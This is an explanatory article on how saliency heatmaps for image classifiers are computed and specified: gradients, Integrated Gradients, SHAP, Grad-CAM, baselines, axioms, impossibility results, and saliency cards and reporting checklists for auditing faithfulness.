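# Auditing saliency methods: how a heatmap is specified and whether it is faithful to the model

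## What is a saliency heatmap, and what can be asked of it?

A saliency heatmap is a coloured overlay that marks which parts of an image mattered to the output of a machine-learning model. If a classifier labels a photograph "gazelle", the heatmap is brightest over the pixels that counted most towards that label. A saliency method produces the heatmap. *Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) describes such a method as a calculation that takes a model, an input and a target label and returns a score for each feature's influence on the output. The score of a single pixel or patch is its attribution. Authors also call the heatmap a saliency map, a sensitivity map or an attribution map.

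Engineers use heatmaps to look for faults in a model, and some clinicians see them beside a prediction about a patient. There are dozens of methods for producing heatmaps, and two methods often give different results for the same model and image. Nobody can check the results against a known answer, because a deep network does not provide a record of which pixels it relied on. People who want to rely on a heatmap therefore need to ask more precise questions than whether it is "correct".

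### Scores, probabilities and gradients

An image classifier is a function that takes a colour image, given as three values per pixel for red, green and blue, and returns one raw score, called a logit, for each class it can recognise. A logit can be any real number, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers over all classes.

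A class's probability can change while its logit, or raw score, stays the same. If the classes cat, dog and horse have logits 2, 1 and 0, the probability of "cat" is about 67%. If the dog logit then falls to 0 and the others stay the same, the probability of "cat" rises to about 79%. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses logits for this reason when generating pictures typical of a class, and its heatmaps start from the logit too.

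The gradient of a class score has one entry per pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which the score changes when that value alone increases by a tiny amount. An entry of 3 means that increasing the pixel value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03, and a negative entry means that a small increase lowers the score. Backpropagation computes every entry in one backward pass through the network. This takes little compute, which is why so many saliency methods start with the gradient.

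### How the main methods compute a heatmap

The simplest method plots the gradient of the score with respect to the image. In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight gives its importance. Simonyan and colleagues applied this reasoning to deep networks by treating the network as roughly linear in a small neighbourhood of the image, with the gradient as the weights. At each pixel, they took the absolute value of the gradient in each of the three colour channels and kept the largest. The heatmap is brightest where a small change to a pixel would change the score most.

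Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the pixel's value. The product tends to look sharper, but Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. They also point out that a pixel with the value 0 always gets 0 in the heatmap. If black is encoded as 0, a black ball on a white background stays dark in the heatmap even when the classifier recognises it correctly.

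Both recipes depend on the slope at the image itself, and slopes can flatten out. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a case with one variable: a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 from then on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x is the only thing that lifted the output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a reference input called the baseline, often a black image, and moves in a straight line to the real image, averaging the gradient on the way:

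attribution of xᵢ = (xᵢ − baselineᵢ) × average of ∂S/∂xᵢ along the line

Here S is the class score. In the one-variable case, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from the baseline of 0 to x = 2, and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is therefore ½, and x gets an attribution of 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole rise in the output. In general, the attributions add up to the score at the image minus the score at the baseline.

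SmoothGrad reduces the speckle in raw gradient heatmaps. Smilkov and colleagues add random noise to copies of the image, compute a heatmap for each copy and average the heatmaps. They saw little further change beyond 50 copies.

Guided Backpropagation alters the backward sweep at ReLUs, units in many networks that pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into 0. Under the rule in *Robust Explainability* (2021), the signal travelling back towards the pixels becomes 0 at a ReLU if the signal is negative there or if the unit's input was negative on the way forward. The pictures are crisp, but they no longer show the true gradient of the score.

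Grad-CAM produces coarser heatmaps. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of small grids, called feature maps, and each grid has high values where some learned pattern appears in the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the class score over each grid to get its weight, add up the weighted grids and set negative totals to 0. For two standard networks the result is only 14 × 14 cells, which software then enlarges to the size of the photograph. They wanted heatmaps that differ between classes. On an image of a cat and a dog, Guided Backpropagation gave nearly the same heatmap for both labels, while Grad-CAM highlighted the cat for one label and the dog for the other.

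Another group of methods changes the image instead of using a gradient. Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), slides a patch across the image and records how far the score drops at each position. RISE hides random portions of the image many times and gives each pixel the average score of the versions in which it stayed visible.

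LIME also switches parts of the image on and off. It then fits a linear formula to the model's outputs, giving more weight to versions close to the original, and uses the coefficients as attributions. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Features are added one at a time, and each feature's attribution is the average change in the output when it is added, taken over all possible orders. Computing this exactly requires the model's output for every subset of features, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call generally infeasible beyond 20 features. Practical versions therefore approximate it, often from a sample of subsets.

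Attention rollout applies to transformers, which split an input into patches or words and update each one using information from the others, in proportions called attention weights. The method averages each layer's table of weights with a table in which each patch or word uses only its own information, then multiplies the averaged tables across layers. The calculation does not use class scores, so the heatmap is the same for every class.

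### A worked example with two features

Suppose a model computes f = 3a + b, and its inputs are a = 1 and b = 6, so the output is 9. The gradient is (3, 1), which ranks a above b. Gradient times input is (3 × 1, 1 × 6) = (3, 6), which ranks b above a. Both calculations are correct, and the model is too simple for a hidden mechanism to explain the different rankings.

The gradient is the right tool for finding which input most affects the output when changed slightly. Raising a by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the output, while raising b by 0.1 adds only 0.1. Gradient times input is suited to dividing the current output of 9 among the inputs, with zero as the baseline. By this measure, b contributes 6.

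In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) use an investment example to show how the gradient differs from the product of gradient and input. Capital in ten years equals 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second, so an investor with a spare dollar should put it into the second. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and the product a global one. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) calls them sensitivity and saliency, and a model can be sensitive to a word that contributed little to the prediction.

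Several of the other methods measure contribution. For f = 3a + b, Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline gives (3, 6), and so does occlusion that replaces one input at a time with zero. Ancona and colleagues proved that the contribution methods they compared all agree on a linear model. On a deep network, which is not linear, these methods can disagree too. Two heatmaps can therefore differ because their methods measure different things or because they handle curvature and interactions differently.

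### Five questions about one heatmap

Whoever receives a heatmap can ask five things about it, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

A heatmap's specification is the full set of choices behind it, from which output is being explained to how the result is drawn, including the baseline if there is one. "The gradient" alone leaves many of these choices open. Smilkov and colleagues note that the gradient would be negative for a dark ball on a bright background. If the heatmap keeps the sign, the ball looks like evidence against the label "ball", but if it shows absolute values, the same numbers make the ball look very important.

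We can ask how faithful a heatmap is, meaning how accurately it represents the model's behaviour on the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of several networks with random numbers, which erased what the networks had learned. The Guided Backpropagation heatmaps hardly changed, so they cannot depend much on that learning.

Stability is the extent to which a heatmap stays the same when nothing relevant to the output has changed. Smilkov and colleagues took a photograph and a copy with noise too faint for a person to notice, and tracked the gradient at one pixel as the image changed gradually from the original to the copy. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the gradient changed a great deal. LIME, SHAP and RISE can produce different heatmaps even when run twice on the same image, because they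 rely on random samples. Boggust and colleagues interviewed a radiologist who worried about such variation, since a small area of a scan can determine a diagnosis.

A heatmap can be faithful to the model without showing what causes the outcome. Suppose a pneumonia classifier has learned to recognise the marker one hospital places on its X-rays, because that hospital treats sicker patients. A heatmap that highlights the marker may be faithful, since the marker does raise the score, but the marker doesn't cause pneumonia. Sarpong and Commey report a smaller error in published applied papers, which is to claim that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution. In the two-feature model, gradient times input gives b an attribution of 6, but raising b by one adds only 1 to the prediction.

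Finally, we can ask whether a heatmap is plausible, meaning that it agrees with what a person expects to see. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a photograph without using a trained model. The outlines looked strikingly like some of the heatmaps, and they fell on parts of the image that seem relevant to the label.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the usual reference for the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg complained that researchers kept confusing the two. They wrote about language models, but little of their argument is specific to text. Their worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that is convincing but wrong about how the model reached it. In their view, people's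 ratings of explanations can measure only plausibility, because someone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation.

Checking whether people make better decisions with the explanation doesn't show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though the highlights are unfaithful by design.

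A heatmap that looks worse can also be more faithful to the network. Speckled gradient heatmaps look like noise, but Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the scattered pixels may be central to the network's decision. Ancona and colleagues warn that people who judge heatmaps by eye will favour methods that match their expectations over methods that better reflect what the network does.

An author can settle the specification by writing everything down, but that doesn't answer the other four questions. The edge detector shows this most clearly. Its specification can be complete, and anyone can rerun it and get the same picture, yet the picture has no connection to any classifier. Guided Backpropagation also has an exact rule, and that rule works just as well on a network full of random weights. Faithfulness depends on how the network behaves, stability on what happens with a near-identical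 image or a second run, causes on the world that produced the data, and plausibility on the person looking. The specification contains none of this, so it has to be tested. Testing still requires the specification, because without it nobody could say which heatmap had passed or failed.

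## What must be specified before a heatmap has a definite meaning?

Two engineers can run Integrated Gradients on the same network and the same X-ray and get different heatmaps without either making a mistake. The method's name does not specify which image to start from, which of the network's numbers to divide among the pixels, or how to colour the result. Sarpong and Commey trace many of the disagreements between methods to five choices and want authors to report them in a checklist.

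| Choice | What it settles | Methods that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, or baseline | What the input is compared with | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT |
| Path | The route from the baseline to the input | Integrated Gradients |
| Value function | The model's output when some features are absent | SHAP |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered versions of the input to try | LIME, occlusion, RISE |
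| Conservation rule | How to share out the score layer by layer | LRP, DeepLIFT |

Every image heatmap also depends on which output it explains and how it is drawn, and a Grad-CAM heatmap depends on the choice of layer too.

### The output being explained

Suppose a network tells two breeds of dog apart with these logits:

husky = 2 × fur + 1 × blue eyes
Shih-tzu = 2 × fur

The gradient of the husky logit is 2 for fur and 1 for blue eyes, so fur is brighter in the heatmap. The gradient of the husky logit minus the Shih-tzu logit is 0 for fur and 1 for blue eyes, so fur disappears from the heatmap. The first heatmap is an answer to "why husky?" and the second is an answer to "why husky and not Shih-tzu?".

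In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call these questions pointwise and contrastive. They also distinguish questions about a single class from questions about a group of classes, such as "why dog?". They used the same network and one photograph of a sports car to produce three Grad-CAM heatmaps, which address why it is a sports car, why it is not a convertible, and why it is not any other car. Most saliency methods address only the pointwise question about one class, so a user with a particular alternative in mind can easily misread the result.

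A contrastive heatmap also needs a contrastive test. Elisha and colleagues black out the most highlighted pixels in steps of 10% and measure how the gap between the two classes' probabilities changes. Older tests mostly track the probability of one class. A method called Iterated Integrated Attributions ranked first on their new scores but third on an older contrastive measure, and they attribute the difference to a problem with the older measure. They may be right, but three of them helped develop the method, and there is no known correct answer to check the measures against.

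The choice between logit and probability changes the question in a similar way. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out how the two gradients are related. With z for logits and p for probabilities, their result for class c can be written as:

∂p_c/∂x = p_c × (∂z_c/∂x − Σᵢ pᵢ ∂zᵢ/∂x)

The bracket measures how much faster the logit of class c rises than the probability-weighted average of all the logits. A feature that raises all the logits equally gets 0, as fur does if husky and Shih-tzu are the only classes. The gradient of a probability therefore already contrasts class c with all the classes. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the corresponding result for Grad-CAM, that before negative values are set to 0, the heatmap for a probability is a combination of the logit heatmaps for every class.

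Probabilities also have a drawback. With two classes, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two logit gradients. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.999, so the gradient almost vanishes when the network is confident. Lerma and Lucas therefore suggest logits for Grad-CAM, although they generally favour probabilities, including for Integrated Gradients. In the experiments in *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), however, Integrated Gradients and related methods localized better with logits. There is no settled convention, even for Grad-CAM. Its inventors used logits, but Lerma and Lucas found Grad-CAM software that uses probabilities.

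Heatmaps computed from logits can be manipulated without changing the model's probabilities. Adding the same quantity to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, even if that quantity varies from image to image. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a network altered in this way so that all its logits depend strongly on one corner of a late layer, while its probabilities stay the same for every image. Grad-CAM heatmaps meant to locate a soccer ball were badly distorted when computed from logits but unchanged when computed from probabilities.

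### The baseline and the path

Integrated Gradients shows most clearly what a baseline and a path contribute. Written with an integral, its attribution for feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average gradient on the way from the baseline x′ (α = 0) to the input x (α = 1).

The function f = min(a + b, 1) adds two features and caps the sum at 1. At the input (1, 1) the sum is 2, so a small change to either feature doesn't change the output, and the gradient is (0, 0). A gradient heatmap would be blank, although the output is 1 and would be 0 if both features were 0.

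With (0, 0) as the baseline, the output at the point (α, α) on the line is min(2α, 1). Both gradients are 1 until α reaches ½ and 0 from then on, so each average is ½. Each feature moves by 1, so each gets an attribution of 1 × ½ = 0.5. The two attributions add up to 1, which is f(1, 1) − f(0, 0).

Software approximates the integral with a sum, so the number of steps must also be reported. With 20 evenly spaced steps, and the gradient at the corner counted as 0, only 9 steps have a gradient of 1. Each feature then gets 0.45, and the total is 0.9 instead of 1. With 300 steps, the total is about 0.99. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise checking whether the attributions add up to the change in score and taking more steps if they don't.

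Changing the baseline can change the attributions. Sarpong and Commey use the example f = a × b at (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), a gets 0 and b gets 1, because only b differs from the baseline. Both results are correct because each divides the increase in f from its own baseline to (1, 1).

Even with a fixed baseline, the attributions depend on the path from the baseline to the input. In the min(a + b, 1) example, suppose a rises from 0 to 1 first, and then b does. The output reaches its maximum while a is rising, so a gets 1 and b gets 0. In the opposite order, b gets 1 and a gets 0. The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives ½ each, the same as the straight-line path.

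Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value do not always agree. For min(a, b) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to a, because a is the smaller value all along the line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value again gives ½ each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, say that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

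### A black baseline on an X-ray

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline for object recognition because the network should give it a score near zero and people see no objects in it. In an X-ray, however, a black area can be the finding. For example, a pneumothorax, which is air that has leaked between the lung and the chest wall, appears dark where lung tissue should be.

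The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) causes the problem. If a pixel and its baseline are both exactly black, the factor is 0, so the pixel's attribution is 0 however strongly the network responds to it. Suppose a pixel in the dark area has the value 0.02, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, and darkening it raises the pneumothorax score, with an average gradient of −5. With a black baseline, its attribution is (0.02 − 0) × (−5) = −0.1, which looks like faint evidence against the disease. Suppose healthy lung tissue would have had the value 0.4 at that spot. With that baseline and the same average gradient, the attribution is (0.02 − 0.4) × (−5) = +1.9. In both cases the attributions still add up to the change in score, so checking the total would not reveal the problem.

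Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, describe the same failure in pressure recordings of the oesophagus, where low values mean that normal muscle contractions are absent. They want a baseline that gets a near-neutral score, looks like a real scan and stays close to the patient's own, so they use a generative model to produce a healthy version of that scan. Across three medical datasets, these baselines gave more faithful heatmaps than black, white, blurred or noisy images, or an average over 50 training images.

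Part of this advantage is built into the formula. The attribution is 0 wherever the healthy version matches the original, so a generator that changes only the diseased area forces the heatmap onto that area. A hospital's marker that the generator leaves in place also gets 0, even if it raises the score a lot. The only sign of this problem would be a "healthy" baseline that still scores high for the disease. An auditor therefore needs to see the baseline image and its score as well as the heatmap.

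Changing the baseline changes what a heatmap explains. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains tumour predictions on microscope slides, which the network receives as sets of encoded patches. It uses patches from tumour-free slides as the baseline, so its heatmaps show what distinguishes a slide from tumour-free ones. It avoids a vector of zeros, which may have an unintended meaning in the encoding, and the dataset average, which leans towards the more common class.

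The meaning of a negative attribution also depends on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients with a black baseline to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They found positive attributions at the edges of lesions and negative ones in the interiors, and concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. Strictly, the negative values mean that brightening the interior from black to its actual colour lowered the score. We can't infer from them what the score would be if the tissue there were healthy.

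### Removing features and passing scores back

SHAP needs the model's output for subsets of features, but an image network only accepts complete images, so the value function must specify how to fill in the missing features. It may use one fixed baseline, or it may average the model's outputs over values from other images. An interventional value function averages over other images regardless of whether they match the features still present, while a conditional one averages only over images that do. These two options support different causal claims.

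The difference appears even in the simple model f = a. Suppose a second feature, b, always equals a in the data, the average of a is 0, and the input has a = b = 1. If missing values come from other images regardless of what is still visible, a gets a Shapley value of 1 and b gets 0. If they come only from images that match the visible features, knowing b reveals a, and each feature gets ½. The model does not use b, so a reader who sees ½ for b needs to know which version produced it. Sarpong and Commey cite a catalogue of at least four different quantities that researchers have called the Shapley value of a feature.

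Occlusion, RISE and LIME need a perturbation distribution, meaning a rule for which altered images to try and how often. For occlusion, this includes the size of the patch and its replacement value. If the patch is black, occlusion gives 0 to any area of an X-ray that is already black, because covering it changes nothing. LIME also needs a rule for how quickly an altered image's weight falls with its distance from the original.

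Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time, keeping the total the same at every layer. In the simplest version, each unit divides its share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. For the earlier model 3a + b with a = 1 and b = 6, the contributions to the output of 9 are 3 and 6, so those are the attributions. Other versions add a small constant to avoid dividing by numbers near zero or give positive contributions extra weight. Users often mix versions across layers, so reproducing an LRP heatmap requires knowing which version was used at each layer. DeepLIFT works similarly but passes back the difference between each unit's activity on the input and on a baseline.

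### The layer and the drawing

Grad-CAM can use the grids of any convolutional layer, and the heatmap depends on which layer is chosen. The last layer is the usual choice, and each cell of its 14 × 14 grid covers a 16 × 16 block of pixels in a 224 × 224 photograph. Software usually smooths the grid when enlarging it, which creates soft outlines that the network never computed. These outlines therefore don't reliably show the boundaries of what the network used.

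The method for combining the colour channels and displaying the result must also be specified. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value of the three channels, while Sundararajan and colleagues combined the channels and displayed the result in two ways in the same paper. They used the attributions to brighten or darken ordinary photographs, but on retinal images they coloured positive values green and negative values red. Absolute values would have made the edges and interiors of the lesions look alike, removing the contrast their conclusion depended on.

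The order of the steps also matters. If a pixel's gradient is +3 on one noisy copy of the image and −3 on the other, SmoothGrad gives 0 when it averages the signed values and 3 when it takes absolute values first. Sarpong and Commey point out that the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model, while the average of absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed model. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* found that gradient methods consistently depended on taking absolute values, whereas basic Grad-CAM-type methods were largely insensitive to it.

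Normalization removes the scale. If the software rescales each heatmap so that its largest value becomes bright red, an image whose highest attribution is 0.001 looks as striking as one whose highest is 5. Normalized heatmaps can show where each image's attributions are concentrated, but not which image had the larger ones. A colour bar labelled with the original values would restore that information.

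### What the axioms guarantee

With so many choices open, researchers have looked for axioms, properties that any reasonable method should have, and proved which methods satisfy them. Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients around two axioms, sensitivity and implementation invariance, and showed that it also satisfies a third, completeness.

*Completeness* requires the attributions to sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. It does not determine how that difference is divided among the pixels. A rule that always assigned the whole difference to the top-left pixel would satisfy completeness.

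*Sensitivity* requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient fails this when the output has flattened out, and the top-left-pixel rule fails it when a different pixel changed. Integrated Gradients meets it because unchanged features get 0, so the one changed feature must get the whole change in output. The top-left-pixel rule also breaks a companion axiom, often called dummy, which requires an attribution of 0 for any feature that the function does not depend on.

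*Implementation invariance* requires a method to give identical attributions for two networks that return the same output on every input. For example, with non-negative inputs a and b, one network computes a − 1 − b and replaces a negative result with 0. Another computes a − 1, replaces a negative result with 0, then subtracts b and again replaces a negative result with 0. The two networks always return the same output, which is 1 at (3, 1). But at that point the simplest LRP rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second, because the contributions inside the networks differ. Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) gives (1.5, −0.5) for both.

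This guarantee depends on which output counts as the function. The altered network with the distorted soccer-ball heatmaps had the same probabilities as the original but different logits. If the heatmaps explain logits, the two networks are different functions, so the axiom allows their heatmaps to differ. A user who cares only about the predictions would call the networks equivalent.

Adding axioms narrows the choice of methods, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that a set of axioms can single out one method. Among methods that follow a single path, Integrated Gradients is the only one that always treats interchangeable features alike. The Shapley value, which averages over several paths, also treats them alike, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge. These results don't determine which baseline or output to use, so Integrated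 Gradients with a black baseline can satisfy every axiom and still hide a pneumothorax on an X-ray.

### A limit on what attributions can tell us

In the example min(a + b, 1), each feature got 0.5 at (1, 1). But with b at 1, the output stays at 1 for any value of a from 0 upwards, so it would be a mistake to infer from a's score that the output would change if a changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this kind of mistake is a general risk for complete and linear methods, which include Integrated Gradients and SHAP.

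A method is linear here if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the same attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary over an interval around its current value, and that the baseline has some values outside that interval. Finally, it assumes that the range of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the interval with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this last condition.

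Now suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases near its current value, and has only the attributions to go by. Let specificity be the chance of answering "rises" when that is true, and sensitivity the chance of answering "falls" when that is true, each taken for the model on which the user does worst. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

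A coin flip scores 0.5 for both, and always answering "falls" scores 0 and 1. No rule for reading the attributions can beat this trade-off. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours within the interval, such as "responds to this pixel" and "ignores it".

A one-dimensional example shows the idea behind the proof. Let the feature be 1 and the baseline 0, so that completeness fixes the attribution at f(1) − f(0). The model f(x) = x gets an attribution of 1. A second model climbs from 0 to 1.2 as x goes from 0 to 0.8, then falls at a slope of −1 to reach 1 at x = 1, so its attribution is also 1. The attributions are identical even though the first model is rising near the input and the second is falling. Because behaviour far from the input can shift the attribution by any amount, Bilodeau and colleagues can build such a pair for any two behaviours and any attribution value.

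A Shapley value near zero does not necessarily mean that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took such values to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment. A user also cannot infer from Integrated Gradients alone whether a network responds to a watermark on an X-ray.

A worst case might be rare in practice, so they also looked at averages. For a simple family of one-feature models with a random coefficient, the attribution's sign gave the wrong local direction between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and compared the attributions with the effects of varying one feature at a time. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables,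 but on images every method was comparable to guessing. The image experiments tested single pixels, so they do not show how well a heatmap identifies a whole region, although the theorem extends to groups of features.

The theorem limits what a user can infer from the results of methods such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which satisfy completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey instead summarize it as proof that no method can satisfy a short list of desirable properties at once, which is a different claim.

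The theorem still allows several kinds of reliable inference. On a linear model, attributions show how the output responds to each feature. The plain gradient, which is not complete, correctly detects whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change. Knowing more about the model or its training could also help, though a limit on how steeply the output can change is not enough by itself. An attribution from a complete method still validly divides the difference in output between the input and the baseline, if that is what someone wants to know.

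A user can also skip the heatmap and query the model directly. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that running the model about 20,000 times with altered pixel values would detect a response more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. They assume a limit on how steeply the output can change, and they count a response as a shift of more than 1% in the output when the pixels change by 5%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this method works for a small set of pixels chosen in advance but not for searching a whole image.

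## What do saliency cards and checklists record, and what do they leave untested?

Several research groups have designed standard forms for describing an explanation method and its test results. Boggust and colleagues designed the saliency card because anyone who wanted to know a saliency method's strengths and weaknesses had to read the original paper and all the later evaluations. A saliency card puts this information in one place, with a summary of the algorithm, an example heatmap, references and entries for ten attributes. The group chose the attributes by looking for recurring properties in 25 papers on saliency methods and 33 evaluations.

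### The ten attributes

Five attributes describe how the method works, and they form a group called methodology.

- *Determinism* is whether the method always returns the same heatmap for the same image, label and model.
- *Hyperparameter dependence* is how much the heatmap depends on settings that the user chooses.
- *Model agnosticism* is how little access to the model the method needs. SHAP needs only inputs and outputs, while Grad-CAM needs gradients and a convolutional layer.
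- *Computational efficiency* is how much computing a heatmap takes.
- *Semantic directness* is how simple it is to explain what an attribution means. LIME is less direct than the gradient, because its attributions come from a second model fitted to the first.

An author can fill in most of these entries from the method's definition, without running an experiment. Computational efficiency is the exception, and Boggust and colleagues measured it by timing 11 methods on one photograph and one standard network, ResNet-50. The plain gradient took around a hundredth of a second and LIME took around ten seconds.

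The other five attributes report test results. Three of them belong to a group called sensitivity.

- *Input sensitivity* is whether the attributions reflect changes to the image that affect the model's output and ignore changes that don't.
- *Label sensitivity* is whether the heatmap responds when the user asks about a different class.
- *Model sensitivity* is whether the heatmap responds to meaningful changes in the model.

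The last group, perceptibility, concerns the person looking at the heatmap.

- *Minimality* is whether the heatmap avoids highlighting unnecessary features.
- *Perceptual correspondence* is whether the pattern that a viewer sees matches the attributions, without misleading visual artefacts.

Researchers have studied some of these attributes much more than others. Of the 33 evaluations, 15 concern input sensitivity and 8 concern model sensitivity, but only 2 concern label sensitivity. The evaluations include proofs as well as experiments. For example, completeness, listed under input sensitivity, and implementation invariance, listed under model sensitivity, are both mathematical axioms.

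Boggust and colleagues classed each published result as a pass, a fail or inconclusive, and they admit that this can be subjective. For example, if a paper reports only that one method beat another, both may have passed, both may have failed, or only the better one may have passed. They therefore want each card to include a written summary of the results.

Some tests of perceptual correspondence measure localization, the overlap between a heatmap and a region that people have marked. Boggust and colleagues warn that these tests are appropriate only when the model is known to rely on the marked region. If it relies on something else, an accurate heatmap will get a low score.

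### How nine users chose a method

To try out the cards, Boggust and colleagues interviewed three machine-learning researchers, three developers of saliency methods, a consultant, a computational biologist and a radiologist. Everyone except the radiologist had used saliency methods. All eight users had chosen methods for their popularity in earlier work, and two also mentioned ease of implementation. They had rarely considered whether a method suited their task, and many were unsure whether it did.

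The interviewees disagreed about which attributes mattered. The biologist worked with long chains of amino acids and wanted minimal heatmaps, because colleagues might otherwise have to examine interactions among hundreds of highlighted features. One of the developers wanted heatmaps that were not minimal, because a minimal one might show just enough features to account for the prediction and leave out a misleading feature that the model also used.

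The radiologist was used to noise in medical images and didn't expect minimal heatmaps, but wanted the same result every time. The radiologist also worried that a software vendor might choose unsuitable settings, because medical images often differ from the datasets researchers use to tune those settings.

Even people who did similar work disagreed about the importance of input sensitivity. One researcher considered it essential because they regularly altered image backgrounds to test models. A developer who worked only with images like those in the training data considered it unimportant.

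Participants could use the cards to compare methods on the attributes they cared about and choose one in a few minutes. The interviews did not test whether the chosen methods gave more faithful heatmaps. Only nine people took part, and four of them came from the interviewers' professional network.

### Is faithfulness too much to ask of every method?

Boggust and colleagues argue that faithfulness is too broad a goal for evaluating saliency methods, and that this is why methods often pass some faithfulness tests and fail others. A complete account of a network would be something like a printout of its weights, so any readable heatmap has to leave things out. Boggust and colleagues want users to decide which properties their task requires and accept weaknesses elsewhere. One developer they interviewed expected every method to be faithful at first, but by the end required only that heatmaps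 respond to changes in the label and the model, not necessarily to changes in the input.

This is a good argument for replacing one overall verdict on faithfulness with several narrower ones, but testing is still necessary. Which tests are needed depends on what someone claims about a model when using a heatmap as evidence. For example, a fairness researcher in the interviews checks whether a model's decision would change if a person's sensitive attributes, such as race, were different. A method with poor input sensitivity could give race a low attribution even though the decision depends on it, and the researcher might then approve a discriminatory model. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that if a method hardly responds to a model's parameters, its heatmaps alone should not be used to support strong claims about how that model reasons.

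### A checklist, a scorecard and a fact sheet

Sarpong and Commey's checklist describes how a method is used in a particular study, whereas a saliency card describes the method in general. Three of the checklist's ten items define the question by specifying the model and output, the features and how they are drawn, and the baseline. Four cover the method, including its axioms, its approximation error and any random seeds. The remaining three cover the evidence authors should report: a randomization test, at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and any known failure modes that could apply.

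One example report uses Integrated Gradients to explain the logit of ResNet-50's predicted class. The baseline is a blurred copy of the photograph. The calculation takes 200 steps, and its error is below 1% relative to a 2,000-step calculation. The method passes a randomization test and scores 0.74 on an insertion test, which restores image regions in order of attribution and tracks the model's score.

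Another researcher could reproduce most of the heatmap's calculation from this report, but the 0.74 is hard to interpret. The report doesn't give the replacement value for regions the test has not yet restored, or the score for restoring regions in random order. The checklist also lets authors choose the measure, so they could try several and report the one with the most favorable result.

*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) proposes a separate card for each test. Each card covers the test's assumptions, its known failures and its "gaming risk", meaning the ways a method could score well without being better. The paper's example is the deletion test, which removes the most highlighted pixels first. A method could score well by highlighting pixels whose removal makes the image look unnatural, because the model might lose confidence for that reason alone.

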